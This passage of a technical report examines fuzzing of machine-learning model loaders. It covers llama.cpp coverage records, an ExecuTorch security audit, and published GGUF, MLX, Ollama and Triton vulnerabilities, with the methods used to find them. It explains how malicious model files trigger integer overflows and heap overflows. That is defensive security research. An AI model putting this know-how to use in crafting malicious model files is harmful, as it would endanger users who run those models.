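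Load settings also affect which code a fuzzer reaches. By default, llama.cpp maps the file into memory and points each tensor to its place there, but it can also load the weights with ordinary file reads. A harness that always uses the default would miss the code for those reads.

Deeper harnesses also tend to run out of memory. Two of Crucible's harnesses reject files with very large counts before calling the loader, because such files could exhaust the machine's memory and stop the fuzzing. As a result, the fuzzer can't find bugs that need a count above the limit. FlashFuzz's cap on tensor sizes has the same drawback.

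A harness that runs a model can fuzz either the model or its input data. Crucible's TensorFlow Lite harness loads and runs a mutated model, as if an attacker had supplied it. Its audio harness for whisper.cpp, a speech-recognition program, loads a trusted model once and then mutates the audio. The developers report that this reaches more than 225 functions that fuzzing the model file cannot reach, but here the attacker controls only the recording.

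### What OSS-Fuzz reached in llama.cpp

Fuzz Introspector, a tool that analyses OSS-Fuzz results, lists every call site that appears reachable from a harness. A call site is a place where one function calls another. The tool then marks the call sites that inputs actually reached. Its report of 12 April 2026 covers six llama.cpp harnesses:

| Harness | Call sites | Call sites never hit | Reachable functions | Functions covered |
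|---|---|---|---|---|
| fuzz_load_model | 7,681 | 98.6% | 1,103 | 56 |
| fuzz_structured | 7,686 | 98.6% | 1,103 | 56 |
| fuzz_inference | 8,990 | 94.0% | 1,521 | 232 |
| fuzz_grammar | 562 | 82.7% | 285 | 19 |
| fuzz_json_to_grammar | 851 | 43.2% | 675 | 511 |
| fuzz_apply_template | 95 | 2.1% | 17 | 7 |

Fuzz Introspector reports 5.53% function coverage for the load harness and 76.3% for the harness that converts JSON descriptions into grammars. A single blocking point accounts for 7,449 of the 7,580 call sites that the load harness never hit. Only the inference harness ran any code in gguf.cpp, which contains the GGUF parser. A month earlier, OSV's *CVE-2026-27940* (2026) had recorded a since-fixed heap buffer overflow in that file.

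The inference harness got further but apparently never ran a model. It entered the parser and began reading the model's settings, then stopped before llama.cpp allocated memory for the tensors. That point alone blocked 5,975 call sites. No harness covered any code in llama-context.cpp or llama-graph.cpp, which prepare a loaded model for use. In the function that reads a model's settings, the harnesses covered 87 of 1,942 lines.

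The load harness had been stuck for months. Fuzz Introspector reports from 28 November 2025, 28 December 2025 and 17 January 2026 recorded almost the same result.

| Date | Load harness: call sites | Never hit | Behind the largest block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 November 2025 | 6,082 | 98.4% | 5,958 |
| 28 December 2025 | 8,098 | 98.9% | 7,974 |
| 17 January 2026 | 8,387 | 98.8% | 8,261 |
| 12 April 2026 | 7,681 | 98.6% | 7,449 |

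The load harness covered 55 functions in November and 56 in April. The inference harness covered 225 in November, 219 in January and 232 in April. Running the same set-up for longer is therefore unlikely to increase either harness's coverage much.

### Reading the percentages

The coverage percentages depend on an estimate of what each harness could reach. According to Fuzz Introspector's *Identify how well a specific function is fuzzed*, a function counts as reached by a fuzzer if static analysis finds a route to it, even if no input took that route.

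The grammar harness shows how much this estimate can change the result. Its function coverage fell from 69% in November to 15% in January, even though the number of functions it covered rose from 17 to 19. The number of functions that appeared reachable rose from 49 to 275. The January report includes dozens of functions for handling a model's vocabulary that were absent in November. The grammar parser had probably gained a call into that code, so the percentage fell without the fuzzer doing any worse.

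The headline percentage also differs from the number of covered functions divided by the number of reachable ones, because Fuzz Introspector counts a reachable function as covered unless it lists it as uncovered. For the inference harness, the headline figure is 22.75%, while dividing covered by reachable functions (232 of 1,521) gives 15.3%. The difference is small for the load harness, at 5.5% against 5.1%. The tool warns that its counts may not add up because static reachability is an approximation.

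Coverage is also a poor measure of how well the fuzzer tested the code it ran, as the toy loader's overflow shows. *Fuzzing Made Easy #8* (2026), from the security firm SRLabs, warns that line coverage can hide shallow paths and recommends measuring branches or smaller regions of code. The firm treats coverage as a way to find what is blocking a fuzzer, so that the tester can remove the obstacle and fuzz again.

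A harness with low coverage can still find bugs in the code it runs. GCVE's *osv-2024-1090* (2024) describes an invalid memory read, since fixed, that OSS-Fuzz found in llama.cpp. The program crashed in clean-up code that the loading function had called to free memory. The load had probably already failed, so the fuzzer may not have needed a valid model to find the bug.

The record covers only OSS-Fuzz's work on llama.cpp. Crucible and other testers may have explored llama.cpp much more thoroughly, and other projects may have better harnesses. ONNX Runtime, for example, already has extensive internal fuzzing, according to Crucible's documentation.

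### Could steering get past the block?

Low coverage can come from poor seeds, a faulty harness or the wrong configuration. Fuzz Introspector does not identify the cause in llama.cpp, but its reports suggest that the load harness or its configuration is a more likely cause than poor seeds.

From November to January, the load harness stopped before the function that opens and parses the GGUF file. The file's contents could not have affected the run by that point, unless the harness also used the fuzzer's bytes for something else, such as the load settings. In April the tool reported the block at a different call site, but the harness still ran nothing in gguf.cpp. The inference harness, in the same project and on the same service, did reach the parser.

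The hit counts also support this. Of the 101 call sites the load harness reached, 71 had fewer than ten hits, whereas 470 of the 483 reached by the JSON harness had at least 50. Fuzz Introspector's *Getting a quick overview of the status of a project* describes measuring coverage with the public collection of inputs saved by OSS-Fuzz. If the llama.cpp reports used the same method, OSS-Fuzz had probably saved very few inputs for the load harness. This would happen if every input stopped at the same place, because none would add coverage.

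Steering is unlikely to help in that situation. Seeds that follow the same path have the same distance from the target, so AFLGo could not use distance to prioritize them. Someone would first have to find and fix whatever stops the harness.

libFuzzer has a simple form of steering of its own. The tester can name a "focus function", and libFuzzer then favours inputs that call it. Fuzz Introspector suggests nine such functions for the load harness, but none of them is in the GGUF parser. Several appear to run during start-up, so nearly every input would call them, and focusing on them would hardly separate good seeds from bad ones.

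The inference harness is a better candidate because its inputs reach the parser. A directed fuzzer could target the allocation of tensor memory and favour files whose execution gets closer to it. But to reach that point, a file needs many correct values, including the architecture's settings and the names and shapes of its tensors. Distance guidance can keep a file with one more correct value only if it also makes the loader run code closer to the target.

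A small, complete model would probably satisfy these conditions from the start, so adding one to the seeds is the obvious first step. If the seeds already include one, something else is causing the block. The tester could then add small models for other architectures. A dictionary of architecture names would also help, and ordinary coverage feedback should keep any file that reaches the code for a new architecture. Steering would be more useful for concentrating on one architecture, for example after a developer changes its loading code.

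Steering a fuzzer towards operators would be harder. Fuzz Introspector found 1,748 functions reachable from the function that runs a model on the CPU, but it found no direct reference to that function in llama.cpp. The program probably calls it through a pointer, which would cause the same problem for a directed fuzzer as the operator registries of larger frameworks do.

### Crucible's three fixed bugs

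Crucible lists three bugs that maintainers have fixed, all in stable-diffusion.cpp, a C++ program for running image-generation models. The fixes went in together on 11 April 2026. All three bugs caused a crash or exhausted memory, and none corrupted memory.

Two of the crashes were in the code that reads safetensors files. In one, a file with invalid JSON raised an uncaught exception, which stopped the program before it reached an existing check for invalid JSON. In the other, the header gave a tensor a size that did not match its data, and an internal check aborted the whole program. The fix makes the loader reject the file instead. This crash was a nuisance for users, but the check may have prevented something worse by stopping the loader from using the wrong size.

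The third bug was in the GGUF reader, which took the length of a metadata name from the file and requested that much memory without setting a limit. A malicious file could make the request large enough to crash the program. The maintainer added a maximum length.

Crucible found these bugs with libFuzzer harnesses, AddressSanitizer and a sanitizer for undefined behaviour. The harness settings may have mattered as much as the mutations. The current stable-diffusion.cpp harness catches exceptions by default, which would hide the first bug. The developers presumably found that bug before they added this feature or with it turned off.

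The three bugs are weak evidence for structure-aware mutation. Byte-level mutation of a valid seed could plausibly have found all of them, since a single changed byte can make JSON invalid, alter a tensor's stated size or enlarge a length field. Crucible's list does not include results from a trial without the structure-aware mutator, or the time each bug took to find. It also leaves out any bugs that maintainers have not fixed, so Crucible may have found memory corruption bugs that are not listed.

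## The 2026 security audit of ExecuTorch

In January and February 2026, the security firm Trail of Bits reviewed PyTorch ExecuTorch, which loads and runs PTE model files on phones and embedded devices. The auditors used manual review, static analysis and undirected fuzzing, so their results allow a rough comparison of the three methods on one codebase. They credit the fuzzer with 23 of their 42 findings. None of the 23 is an integer overflow, although unchecked integer arithmetic was the most widespread problem in the code.

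Cygan, Vandevanter and Dahlgren spent nine engineer-weeks auditing ExecuTorch (*PyTorch ExecuTorch Security Assessment*, 2026). They rated 8 findings as high severity, 14 as medium and 19 as low, and left one unrated. The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF) arranged the audit with support from Alpha-Omega, a project that funds open-source security work.

The auditors concentrated on the C++ code that loads and runs models. They looked for ways a malicious PTE file could corrupt memory and found several. In the worst cases, a file could make the program write outside a heap block, which might let an attacker run code on the device.

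### What each method found

The auditors list the fuzzer's findings by name. They credit three other findings to custom search rules and one to compiler warnings. They don't name a tool for the remaining 15, which presumably came from reading the code.

| Type of bug | Fuzzing | Reading | Reading and custom rules | Compiler warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integer overflow in a size or bounds check | 0 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
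| Other out-of-bounds access or memory corruption | 8 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Null pointer | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Value of the wrong type, or missing entry | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Endless loop or excessive memory use | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Other | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **23** | **15** | **3** | **1** |

The fuzzer found more bugs, but they were less serious on average:

| Severity | Fuzzing | Reading | Reading and custom rules | Compiler warnings |
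|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Medium | 7 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Low | 14 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Undetermined | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Two of the fuzzer's 23 findings were high severity, compared with six of the audit's other 19. Fourteen of the 23 were null pointers, wrong types, endless loops or excessive memory use, which mostly just stop or hang the program. The fuzzer also found eight other memory errors, including a high-severity write outside a heap block. A reversed comparison caused that write by letting the program accept buffers that were too small.

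These counts are a poor measure of each method's efficiency. The auditors did not give the methods equal time or report how much time each one took. Each bug is also counted only once, so a bug found by reading the code is not counted under fuzzing, even though the fuzzer might have found it later. At least one attribution is uncertain, since a low-severity pointer error is listed under fuzzing but its description attributes it to CodeQL, a static analyser.

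The totals also depend on how the auditors grouped bugs into findings, and would be very different if they had counted each faulty line separately. Three of the fuzzer's findings are crashes on values of the wrong type, and the developers fixed all three with one set of changes. Another finding covers 74 unsafe lookups in a single file.

### Search rules for one mistake

Many of the overflows were in checks of the form `offset + size <= limit`. Such a check should ensure that data lies inside the file, but the sum can wrap around. With 8-bit integers, an offset of 250 and a size of 20 add up to 270, which wraps around to 14. If the limit is 100, the check passes even though the offset alone exceeds it.

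The safe version first checks that the offset is within the limit, then that the size is no more than the limit minus the offset. Neither step can wrap around. In the example, the first step rejects the offset of 250.

After finding mistakes like this, the auditors wrote rules for Semgrep, a tool that searches source code for patterns. A rule for bounds checks found 12 more instances, a rule for multiplying a count by an element size found 4, and a rule for functions that add or multiply a list of numbers found 10. Rules for endless loops and badly initialised pointers found nothing new.

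The 26 variants amount to fewer than 26 additional bugs, because some repeat lines already listed in other numbered findings and at least one adds floating-point numbers, which cannot cause an integer overflow. Several are in example programs, which still matter because, as Cygan and colleagues point out, other developers copy them.

General-purpose rules found much less. Semgrep's public rules and Trail of Bits' private ones found only a problem that the auditors had already reported, in a Python tool that loaded pickle data from debugging files. Cppcheck, another static analyser, found nothing relevant to security in ExecuTorch's own code. Writing the custom rules required reading the code first, but they probably worked better because they looked for ExecuTorch's own checking macros and size functions, which a general rule would not recognise.

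Custom rules can miss bugs as well. The auditors published a CodeQL query for overflows in bounds checks, but it skips 64-bit arithmetic because overflow is less likely there. On a 64-bit machine, the query would therefore miss many of the overflows they found.

With extra warnings switched on, the compiler produced a much longer list of 944 problems, of which 681 were conversions between signed and unsigned integers and 201 were conversions from 64 to 32 bits. The auditors think most are harmless, but a real bug would be hard to notice among so many. The list would also be far too long to use as targets for a directed fuzzer.

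### Why the fuzzer missed the overflows

The harness probably never ran the code behind about five of the nine overflow findings. These were in the CUDA and Vulkan GPU code, the loaders that read from disk, a fallback memory allocator and a helper for creating tensors. The harness read models from memory, supplied its own allocators and ran on a CPU. No fuzzer, directed or undirected, could have found those five with this harness.

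The other four findings were in code that the harness could reach. They affected a tensor's size in bytes, the position of constant data, the expected file size, and the bounds check in the loader that reads from memory. As in the toy loader, coverage feedback does not guide a fuzzer towards the values that make such calculations wrap around.

AddressSanitizer would also miss the overflow itself, because it reports an error only when the program goes on to access memory outside a block. For the tensor-size bug, the auditors demonstrated such an access with a file they built by hand, in which an operator wrote past the end of a buffer. The harness does not appear to include ExecuTorch's standard operators, so the fuzzer may not have been able to trigger that write even with the right sizes. The auditors used a sanitizer for undefined behaviour only occasionally, and they advise the developers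 to run other sanitizers much more.

Another possible explanation for some of the misses is that ExecuTorch's developers, who fixed bugs during the audit, corrected the overflows before the fuzzer had much time to find them. The auditors don't report how long they ran the fuzzer or how much code it covered.

A fuzzer can reach a bug without triggering it, as one line of ExecuTorch shows. The line handles an instruction that frees a tensor's memory, and the model file supplies the tensor's position in a list. The fuzzer found that the program crashed if the item at that position was not a tensor, which is a low-severity bug. The line also did not check whether the position was inside the list. This high-severity bug is not among the fuzzer's credited findings.

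A reader could spot the missing check by comparing the instruction with two similar ones nearby that did check their positions. The fuzzer's crash may have first drawn the auditors' attention to the line. If so, code reading and fuzzing worked well together, but steering would have added little because the fuzzer had already reached that line.

### A simple harness after earlier fuzzing

ExecuTorch already had a large test suite and some fuzzing when the audit began, but Cygan and colleagues still found many severe bugs with what they call a relatively simple harness. The harness was a cut-down version of ExecuTorch's own example program for running models. Under libFuzzer, it loaded a PTE file, prepared the inputs and ran the model.

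A language model wrote the build changes, a fuzzing dictionary and the first version of the harness. The auditors then adjusted the harness repeatedly. They investigated each crash and reproduced it on a clean build of ExecuTorch to rule out false alarms. They don't say how many crashes they rejected, so readers cannot judge from the audit how reliable the model's draft was.

ExecuTorch can pass part of a model to a backend, a separate library that runs it on particular hardware. Besides the core loader, the auditors' harness included XNNPACK, a backend for CPUs. Nine of the fuzzer's 23 findings involved XNNPACK, and four of those were medium-severity memory errors, which the developers have since fixed.

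XNNPACK's part of a PTE file is a separate FlatBuffers structure with its own counts and offsets. ExecuTorch passed this structure to the backend without running the standard FlatBuffers check that offsets stay within the data. Earlier fuzzing probably did not cover this code well, since the auditors recommend extending the fuzz tests to backends. The llama.cpp coverage records suggest a similar problem, since the harness there also limited what the fuzzer could test.

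The audit's harness also skipped files that contained more than one method (a separately callable part of the model) and did not read the model's outputs. One low-severity bug, which the developers have only partly fixed, stopped the fuzzer from exploring the code beyond it. Fixing such a bug or working around it in the harness can uncover more bugs without any change to the fuzzer.

### What a directed run might have added

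The auditors report no directed fuzzing, so its likely value here can only be inferred. But their custom rules produced a short list of suspect lines that a directed fuzzer could have used as targets.

For most of these lines, a directed fuzzing run would probably have added little to reading the code. A programmer can see that `offset + size` may wrap around and correct the check in a few minutes without a file that triggers the bug. The correction is worth making even if no such file exists.

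Many of the suspect lines would also be difficult to fuzz. The rule for lists of numbers found ten instances, eight of which are in code for Arm, Qualcomm or MediaTek hardware or for the Vulkan graphics interface. Several of the suspect bounds checks are in code for Apple, NVIDIA or Qualcomm hardware. A fuzzer would need that hardware or a substitute for it, whereas Semgrep needs only the source code.

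Directed fuzzing could have been more useful for deciding which bugs were urgent, because a crash from a complete PTE file proves that an attacker can reach the faulty line of code. A match from a search rule only shows that the line looks wrong. But directing the fuzzer toward that line would not have helped it find the values needed to cause a crash.

Even a confirmed crash would not settle a bug's priority, which can also depend on how people use the software, and fuzzing cannot reveal that. The auditors found the same faulty check in the loaders that read from disk and in the one that reads from memory, but rated it high in the disk loaders and low in the memory loader. They considered the bug harder to exploit in the memory loader because devices that use it usually have their model built in or get it from trusted storage.

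The undirected fuzzer reached the XNNPACK backend, perhaps because its dictionary contained XNNPACK's names and markers. Reaching the backend might otherwise have been a good test of steering, because ExecuTorch calls its backends through a common interface, which may hide them from AFLGo's call graph as an operator registry does.

Testing fixes looks like the best use for a directed fuzzer. After a fix to the reversed comparison, the auditors' undirected fuzzer found a second high-severity memory problem in the same function. AFLGo's developers proposed aiming at recently changed lines for cases like this. A directed fuzzer might have found the second problem sooner, but the auditors don't say how long theirs took.

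By late April, the developers had made more than 30 sets of changes in response to the audit. Cygan and colleagues checked these over three days, apparently by reading them, since they mention no new fuzzing. A directed fuzzer could have used each set of changes as a short list of recent targets in code that had already contained a bug. Someone could still try this on the old and new versions of ExecuTorch by running the audit's own harness with and without steering the fuzzer toward those targets.

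### The auditors' advice

The auditors advised developers not to use ExecuTorch for models from untrusted sources until its validation has improved significantly. They were convinced that more high-severity bugs remained, because they had found so many in a limited time. They did not review several backends in depth, including those for Apple's Core ML, Qualcomm, MediaTek and Samsung. They searched the operators for dangerous patterns but did not check each operator, and they left out the Android and iOS layers.

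The audit's main technical recommendation is to validate a file's contents as soon as the program reads them. It should be impossible to create an object from invalid values, and each function's documentation should state whether the function expects valid input or checks the input itself. In the audited version, different parts of the code made different assumptions. For example, the usual code for creating a tensor checked that two of its lists had the same length, but the code for tensors stored in a separate file did not.

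The auditors also recommend using functions that detect overflow for every size calculation and bounds check. ExecuTorch already had such functions, and its basic memory allocator used them. But a specialised version of the allocator replaced the allocation routine with one that did not, which caused one of the high-severity bugs. Because programmers can easily bypass these functions, the auditors suggest making their use a coding standard.

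ExecuTorch also let developers leave out the full FlatBuffers check to make the program smaller, which is useful on embedded devices. Without the check, a position stored in the file could lead the program to memory outside the file's data. The auditors say that some form of this check must always run, and that the developers could write a faster version if the standard one is too slow.

The auditors suggest considering a memory-safe language, such as Rust or Go, for the next generation of the library. In these languages, an out-of-bounds access normally stops the program instead of silently corrupting memory, and Rust can also be set to stop on an integer overflow. Switching would remove most of the danger from the bugs they found, but a malicious file could still crash an application, and backends written in C or C++ would still have their own risks.

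The auditors also recommend continuous fuzzing with sanitizers as part of the normal development process. They advise covering more interfaces and backends, but do not specifically recommend directed fuzzing. Broader coverage makes sense for ExecuTorch because an undirected fuzzer with a simple harness was still finding bugs.

### Fixes and earlier vulnerabilities

The developers had resolved 37 of the 42 findings by the end of the fix review, which ran from 27 to 29 April 2026.

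| Severity | Resolved | Partly resolved | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Medium | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Low | 16 | 1 | 2 |
| Undetermined | 0 | 1 | 0 |

All nine integer overflow findings were resolved. The developers partly resolved one high-severity problem by disabling, in open-source builds, the outdated feature that caused it. They still used the feature internally but planned to move away from it.

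Some of the fixes should prevent related bugs. The developers added a validation step that runs when ExecuTorch loads a program and rejects tensors whose size calculation would overflow. They also made the full FlatBuffers check part of the default build and extended fuzzing to more of the code. The review covered only the changes made for the audit, so it does not show that the rest of ExecuTorch is safe. OSTIF advises users to update to the latest release.

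ExecuTorch had a record of similar bugs before the audit. OSV's *CVE-2025-54949* (2025), published in August 2025, describes a heap buffer overflow in model loading. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, covers a group of related buffer overflows in *CVE-2025-54951* (2025). Averlon's *CVE-2025-54950* describes an out-of-bounds access, and GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Executorch package* lists another with a separate fix.

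Two other vulnerabilities from 2025 were integer overflows. The one described in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54952* (2025) made ExecuTorch reserve too little memory, much as the toy loader does. The other, CVE-2025-30405, could make ExecuTorch place objects outside the memory reserved for them, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-332* (2026). All six vulnerabilities have fixes. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54949* (2025) lists a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 for the heap overflow, and the other three vulnerabilities from August have the same score.

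The audit began about five months after the August advisories and still produced nine integer overflow findings. The developers had evidently fixed the reported overflows without finding every similar calculation. A directed fuzzer aimed at the 2025 fixes would have concentrated on those lines and the code paths leading to them, so it could easily have missed the same mistake in another loader or backend. A search rule based on one of the fixed bugs could have checked the whole codebase for the same mistake.

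## What published vulnerabilities in model loaders show

Most of the published memory errors covered here occurred because a model loader miscalculated a size or used a length from the file without checking it. The public records seldom describe how the errors were found. Only one source credits fuzzing with finding a particular memory error, and none mentions directed fuzzing.

### The GGUF overflows of January 2024

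In January 2024, two security teams independently reported heap overflows in llama.cpp's GGUF parser. Archibald's *GGML GGUF File Format Vulnerabilities* describes five that the data company Databricks reported. In four of them, the parser made the toy loader's mistake when it multiplied a count from the file by the size of one item. The counts were for metadata entries, tensors and two kinds of array. In the fifth, the parser added to a string's length, and the sum could wrap around. Archibald also describes a sixth bug, in which the parser used a type code from the file to look up an element's size in a table without checking that the code was a valid position.

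The developers merged fixes for all six on 29 January, six days after Databricks contacted them. Francesco Benvenuto of Cisco Talos, another security team, found one of the array overflows at about the same time. Cisco Talos' *CVE-2024-21825* says that Databricks reported the same vulnerability independently. Databricks' list gives what appears to be that bug a different identifier, CVE-2024-25668, so a count of CVEs would include it twice. Crucible's *Known CVEs* attributes five heap overflows from that month to Benvenuto, so there may be more duplicates.

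Neither team says how it found the bugs. The Talos advisory includes an AddressSanitizer report, but the report would look the same whether a fuzzer or a person had made the file. Archibald writes that the parser did almost no bounds checking, so reading the code may well have been enough to find the bugs. Two teams finding the same bug within days also suggests that it was easy to find, and steering a fuzzer helps little with such bugs.

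### A fix that missed a similar bug

A year and a half later, the parser still had unchecked arithmetic. OSV published CVE-2025-53630, the integer overflow mentioned at the start, on 10 July 2025. According to a blog post by t1b4n3, the parser added up the sizes of all the tensors in a file without checking that the total fitted in a 64-bit integer. If the total overflowed, the parser could read and write outside a heap block.

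The developers fixed that calculation but missed a similar one in the same function. MITRE's *llama.cpp has a Heap Buffer Overflow via Integer Overflow in `mem_size` Calculation* (2026), published on 12 March 2026, describes the new bug, CVE-2026-27940, as a bypass of the earlier fix. The parser again reserved too little memory and then wrote data from the file past the end of the block. The developers fixed this bug in build b8146.

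The toy loader shows how a correct fix can still be incomplete. Suppose it uses 8-bit integers and a file contains tensors of 100, 90 and 50 bytes. Their total is 240, which passes a new check that the total fits. The loader then adds 24 bytes for its own records, which the check doesn't cover, and the result of 264 wraps around to 8. The public records don't give the arithmetic of the real bug, but according to its title, it is in the calculation of how much memory to reserve.

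The developers fixed a third size calculation between these two bugs. Intruder, a security company, describes an overflow in the function that calculates a tensor's size in bytes. The function could return far too small a size, which let a GGUF file pass the memory checks and cause a heap overflow later. Build b7824 contains the fix.

A fix can also be incomplete because it reaches only one copy of the code. llama.cpp contains its own copy of ggml, and the July 2025 fix went into that copy first. A message in Debian's *Bug#1109124* (2025), written the day after publication, says that the main ggml project did not have the fix yet. Debian could not simply switch to the newest llama.cpp either, because that version no longer built with the older ggml.

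### Aiming at the patched function

Code around a recent security fix is the classic target for directed fuzzing, because the fix points to a few places where a programmer has already made a mistake. AFLGo found overflows in libxml2 this way. There was also plenty of time to try this on the GGUF parser, since more than seven months passed between the publication of CVE-2025-53630 and 25 February 2026, when the identifier for the second bug was reserved.

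No published run shows that a directed fuzzer would have caught the second bug, and directing it probably would not have helped much. In libxml2, a fuzzer could make progress by reaching code that the fixes had missed, but both GGUF bugs were in one function that runs whenever llama.cpp parses a file. A harness that calls the parser directly and a few valid seeds would therefore get a fuzzer most of the way to the size calculations.

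The fuzzer would then need the right values. In the 8-bit example, the tensors must total between 232 and 255 bytes to pass the new check and still overflow at the next step, which is 24 of 256 possible totals, or about 9%. With 64-bit integers, a window of 24 values would cover about one in 770 quadrillion possible totals. Fuzzers do better than uniform guessing because they try extreme numbers, but neither AFLGo nor DAFL rewards a total for being closer to the window.

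Someone may have found the second bug by reading the first advisory and checking every other size calculation in the function by hand, which would probably take less time than setting up a directed fuzzer. Two entries from the security company Positive Technologies name the reporters, Yuuoniy for the first bug (*PT-2025-29152*, 2025) and Adi0X90 for the second (*PT-2026-24951*, 2026), but neither explains how the reporter found the bug.

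### Bugs outside the main parser

A GGUF file also contains the model's vocabulary, the list of text fragments (tokens) it reads and writes. In June 2025, the llama.cpp developers fixed CVE-2025-49847, a buffer overflow in the code that loads this list. Debian (2025) explains that the code converted a token's length to a signed 32-bit integer before comparing it with the size of the buffer, so a very large length could pass the check, and the program then copied the whole token.

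The same mistake is easy to see with 8-bit integers. An unsigned length of 200 becomes −56 when the program treats it as signed. Because −56 is less than the size of a 16-byte buffer, the check passes, but the program still copies 200 bytes. llama.cpp's advisory (2025) rates the real bug as high severity. OSV's *CVE-2025-52566* (2025) records a similar confusion of signed and unsigned numbers in llama.cpp's tokenizer, which was fixed in build b5721.

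Ordinary compiler warnings would probably have missed the vocabulary bug because the programmer had written the conversion explicitly, which marks it as intentional. A search rule for explicit conversions inside length checks could have found it. A fuzzer would have needed a harness that loads the vocabulary.

MLX, a framework for machine learning on Apple's chips, has also had vulnerabilities in its file loaders. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-62608* (2025), a malicious file in the NumPy array format could make MLX read a few bytes past the end of a heap block, which might crash the program or reveal data. MITRE's *CVE-2025-62609* (2025) describes a crash when MLX loaded a malicious GGUF file. MLX read the file with an outside library, gguflib, and did not check a pointer from the library before using it. Version 0.29.4 fixed both bugs.

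The GGUF crash in MLX shows that fixing llama.cpp's parser does not protect everyone who opens GGUF files, because some programs use a different parser. Other programs share ggml, and Crucible notes that two of them, whisper.cpp and stable-diffusion.cpp, inherit its parser bugs. One mistake in ggml can therefore affect all the programs that share it until each project updates its copy.

GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mlx package* lists the test environment for both MLX bugs as Ubuntu Linux with the Clang compiler. This setup is consistent with fuzzing, since Clang includes libFuzzer and AddressSanitizer, but it is equally consistent with someone reading the code and building a file to confirm each bug.

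### Ollama and Triton at Pwn2Own Berlin

In *Breaking AI Inference Systems*, presented at Black Hat Europe 2025, Ventuzelo and Benazzouz of the security company FuzzingLabs give the clearest account of fuzzing finding a loader bug. They describe preparing for Pwn2Own, a contest that pays for working attacks on current software. The organisers added an AI category with six targets for the 2025 Berlin contest. The team started with Ollama, a program for running language models locally, and Triton, NVIDIA's server for running models.

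Four weeks before the contest, the team found a heap overflow in Ollama by fuzzing malformed model files. Ollama's Go code accepted metadata fields that were too long, and its C++ code copied one of these fields into a fixed-size buffer without checking its length. The team had almost finished a working exploit when, two weeks before the contest, the developers removed the bug in a large rewrite without announcing a security fix.

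This overflow was probably much easier for a fuzzer to trigger than the GGUF arithmetic bugs, because it required an overlong field rather than a total that wrapped around, and lengthening a field is a common mutation. Ventuzelo and Benazzouz do not name the fuzzer, give its running time or mention a chosen target, so their result supports fuzzing model files but not steering the fuzzer toward particular code.

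A directed fuzzer might also have had trouble with the boundary between Go and C++. Its analysis of the C++ code would not normally show which Go functions call that code or what they check first. The tester could target the C++ function directly, but would then have to confirm that a real model file could reach it through the Go code.

The team's successful entry, against Triton, used a logic error rather than memory corruption. Triton put a model's name into a system command without sanitizing it, so an attacker could use a malicious name to run other commands. NVIDIA already knew about the bug, but the team still received $15,000. NVIDIA released a fix for the bug, CVE-2025-23316, in September 2025.

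Four of the seven contest entries against Triton used bugs that NVIDIA already knew about. According to Ventuzelo and Benazzouz, NVIDIA had assigned four engineers to examine Triton and its Container Toolkit before the contest, who found more than 20 bugs. NVIDIA then published 17 CVEs in August and five more in September. A count of public Triton bugs before the contest would have missed most of the bugs NVIDIA knew about.

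### How common memory errors are

Memory errors seem to be a small share of the bugs users report, but the best available study does not allow a precise estimate. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) classified 929 bugs in five programs for running language models, including llama.cpp and vLLM. The bugs were sampled from closed GitHub issues up to December 2024.

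Crashes made up 65% of the reported symptoms, but many had nothing to do with memory safety. Of the 603 crashes, 132 happened while users were setting up the software, including one where the program would not compile because a file was missing. Another 108 happened while users were converting a model to a different format, and the other 363 while the program was starting, loading a model or running it.

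The study has no category for memory-safety bugs. The nearest is faulty resource management, with 37 cases, or about 4% of the causes. Only four of these involved releasing a resource incorrectly, which can cause a double free or a use after free. Another 17 cases were numerical errors, such as overflow or division by zero, and other memory errors could be counted under broader categories such as faulty algorithms.

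Model loaders accounted for 21% of the bugs in vLLM and 16% in DeepSpeed. In llama.cpp, the largest shares were in the conversion tools (18%) and the operators (16%). Many of the loader bugs were probably compatibility problems, since programs need changes to support each new family of models. Liu and colleagues attribute 65 cases across the five programs to unsupported or wrongly configured models.

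Security bugs are also likely to be missing from the sample. llama.cpp's security policy, as packaged in early 2026, was for researchers to report vulnerabilities privately and not as public issues. If the same rule applied in 2024, a study of public issues would have missed bugs like the January 2024 overflows. The study therefore shows what goes wrong for ordinary users but gives little idea of what an attacker could do with a malicious file.

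### How researchers found the bugs

Most of the sources leave the method out.

| Bug | Mistake | Fixed | How found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGUF overflows from Databricks and Talos | Unchecked counts and lengths | January 2024 | Not stated |
| Ollama heap overflow | Field too long for its space | 2025, before Pwn2Own | Fuzzing |
| CVE-2025-49847, llama.cpp vocabulary | Length converted to a signed number | Build b5662 | Not stated |
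| CVE-2025-53630, GGUF parser | Total of tensor sizes wraps around | July 2025 | Recorded as unknown |
| Tensor size function in ggml | Size in bytes wraps around | Build b7824 | Not stated |
| CVE-2026-27940, GGUF parser | Memory size wraps around | Build b8146 | Recorded as unknown |
| CVE-2025-62608, MLX | Read past a heap block | Version 0.29.4 | Recorded as unknown |
| CVE-2025-62609, MLX | Unchecked pointer | Version 0.29.4 | Recorded as unknown |

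"Unknown" comes from a field in the official CVE record that can show how a bug was found. The field has this value in GCVE's record for the first GGUF bug, MITRE's record for the second, and both MLX records, including MITRE's *CVE-2025-62608* (2025). The value doesn't show whether the reporter used a fuzzer.

In *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*, Tokarev and Itach (2026) report ten llama.cpp vulnerabilities from an audit for the security company Cyera and explain their method. They concentrated on places where llama.cpp's C and C++ code takes over from safer languages or relies on outside data, including GGUF metadata. They found the use-after-free bugs by reading the code. They traced how it creates and frees objects in normal use, then looked for an order in which one of two threads running at once could free an object that the other still needed.

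Choosing these boundaries also directs effort, but it relies on the researchers' knowledge of where programmers tend to make wrong assumptions, whereas AFLGo uses distance. A fuzzer that changes one model file at a time would have trouble finding such bugs because they depend on the timing of two threads as well as on the input. UAFuzz rewards the right order of events, but its developers did not design it to search through possible timings between threads.

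### AI systems that look for bugs

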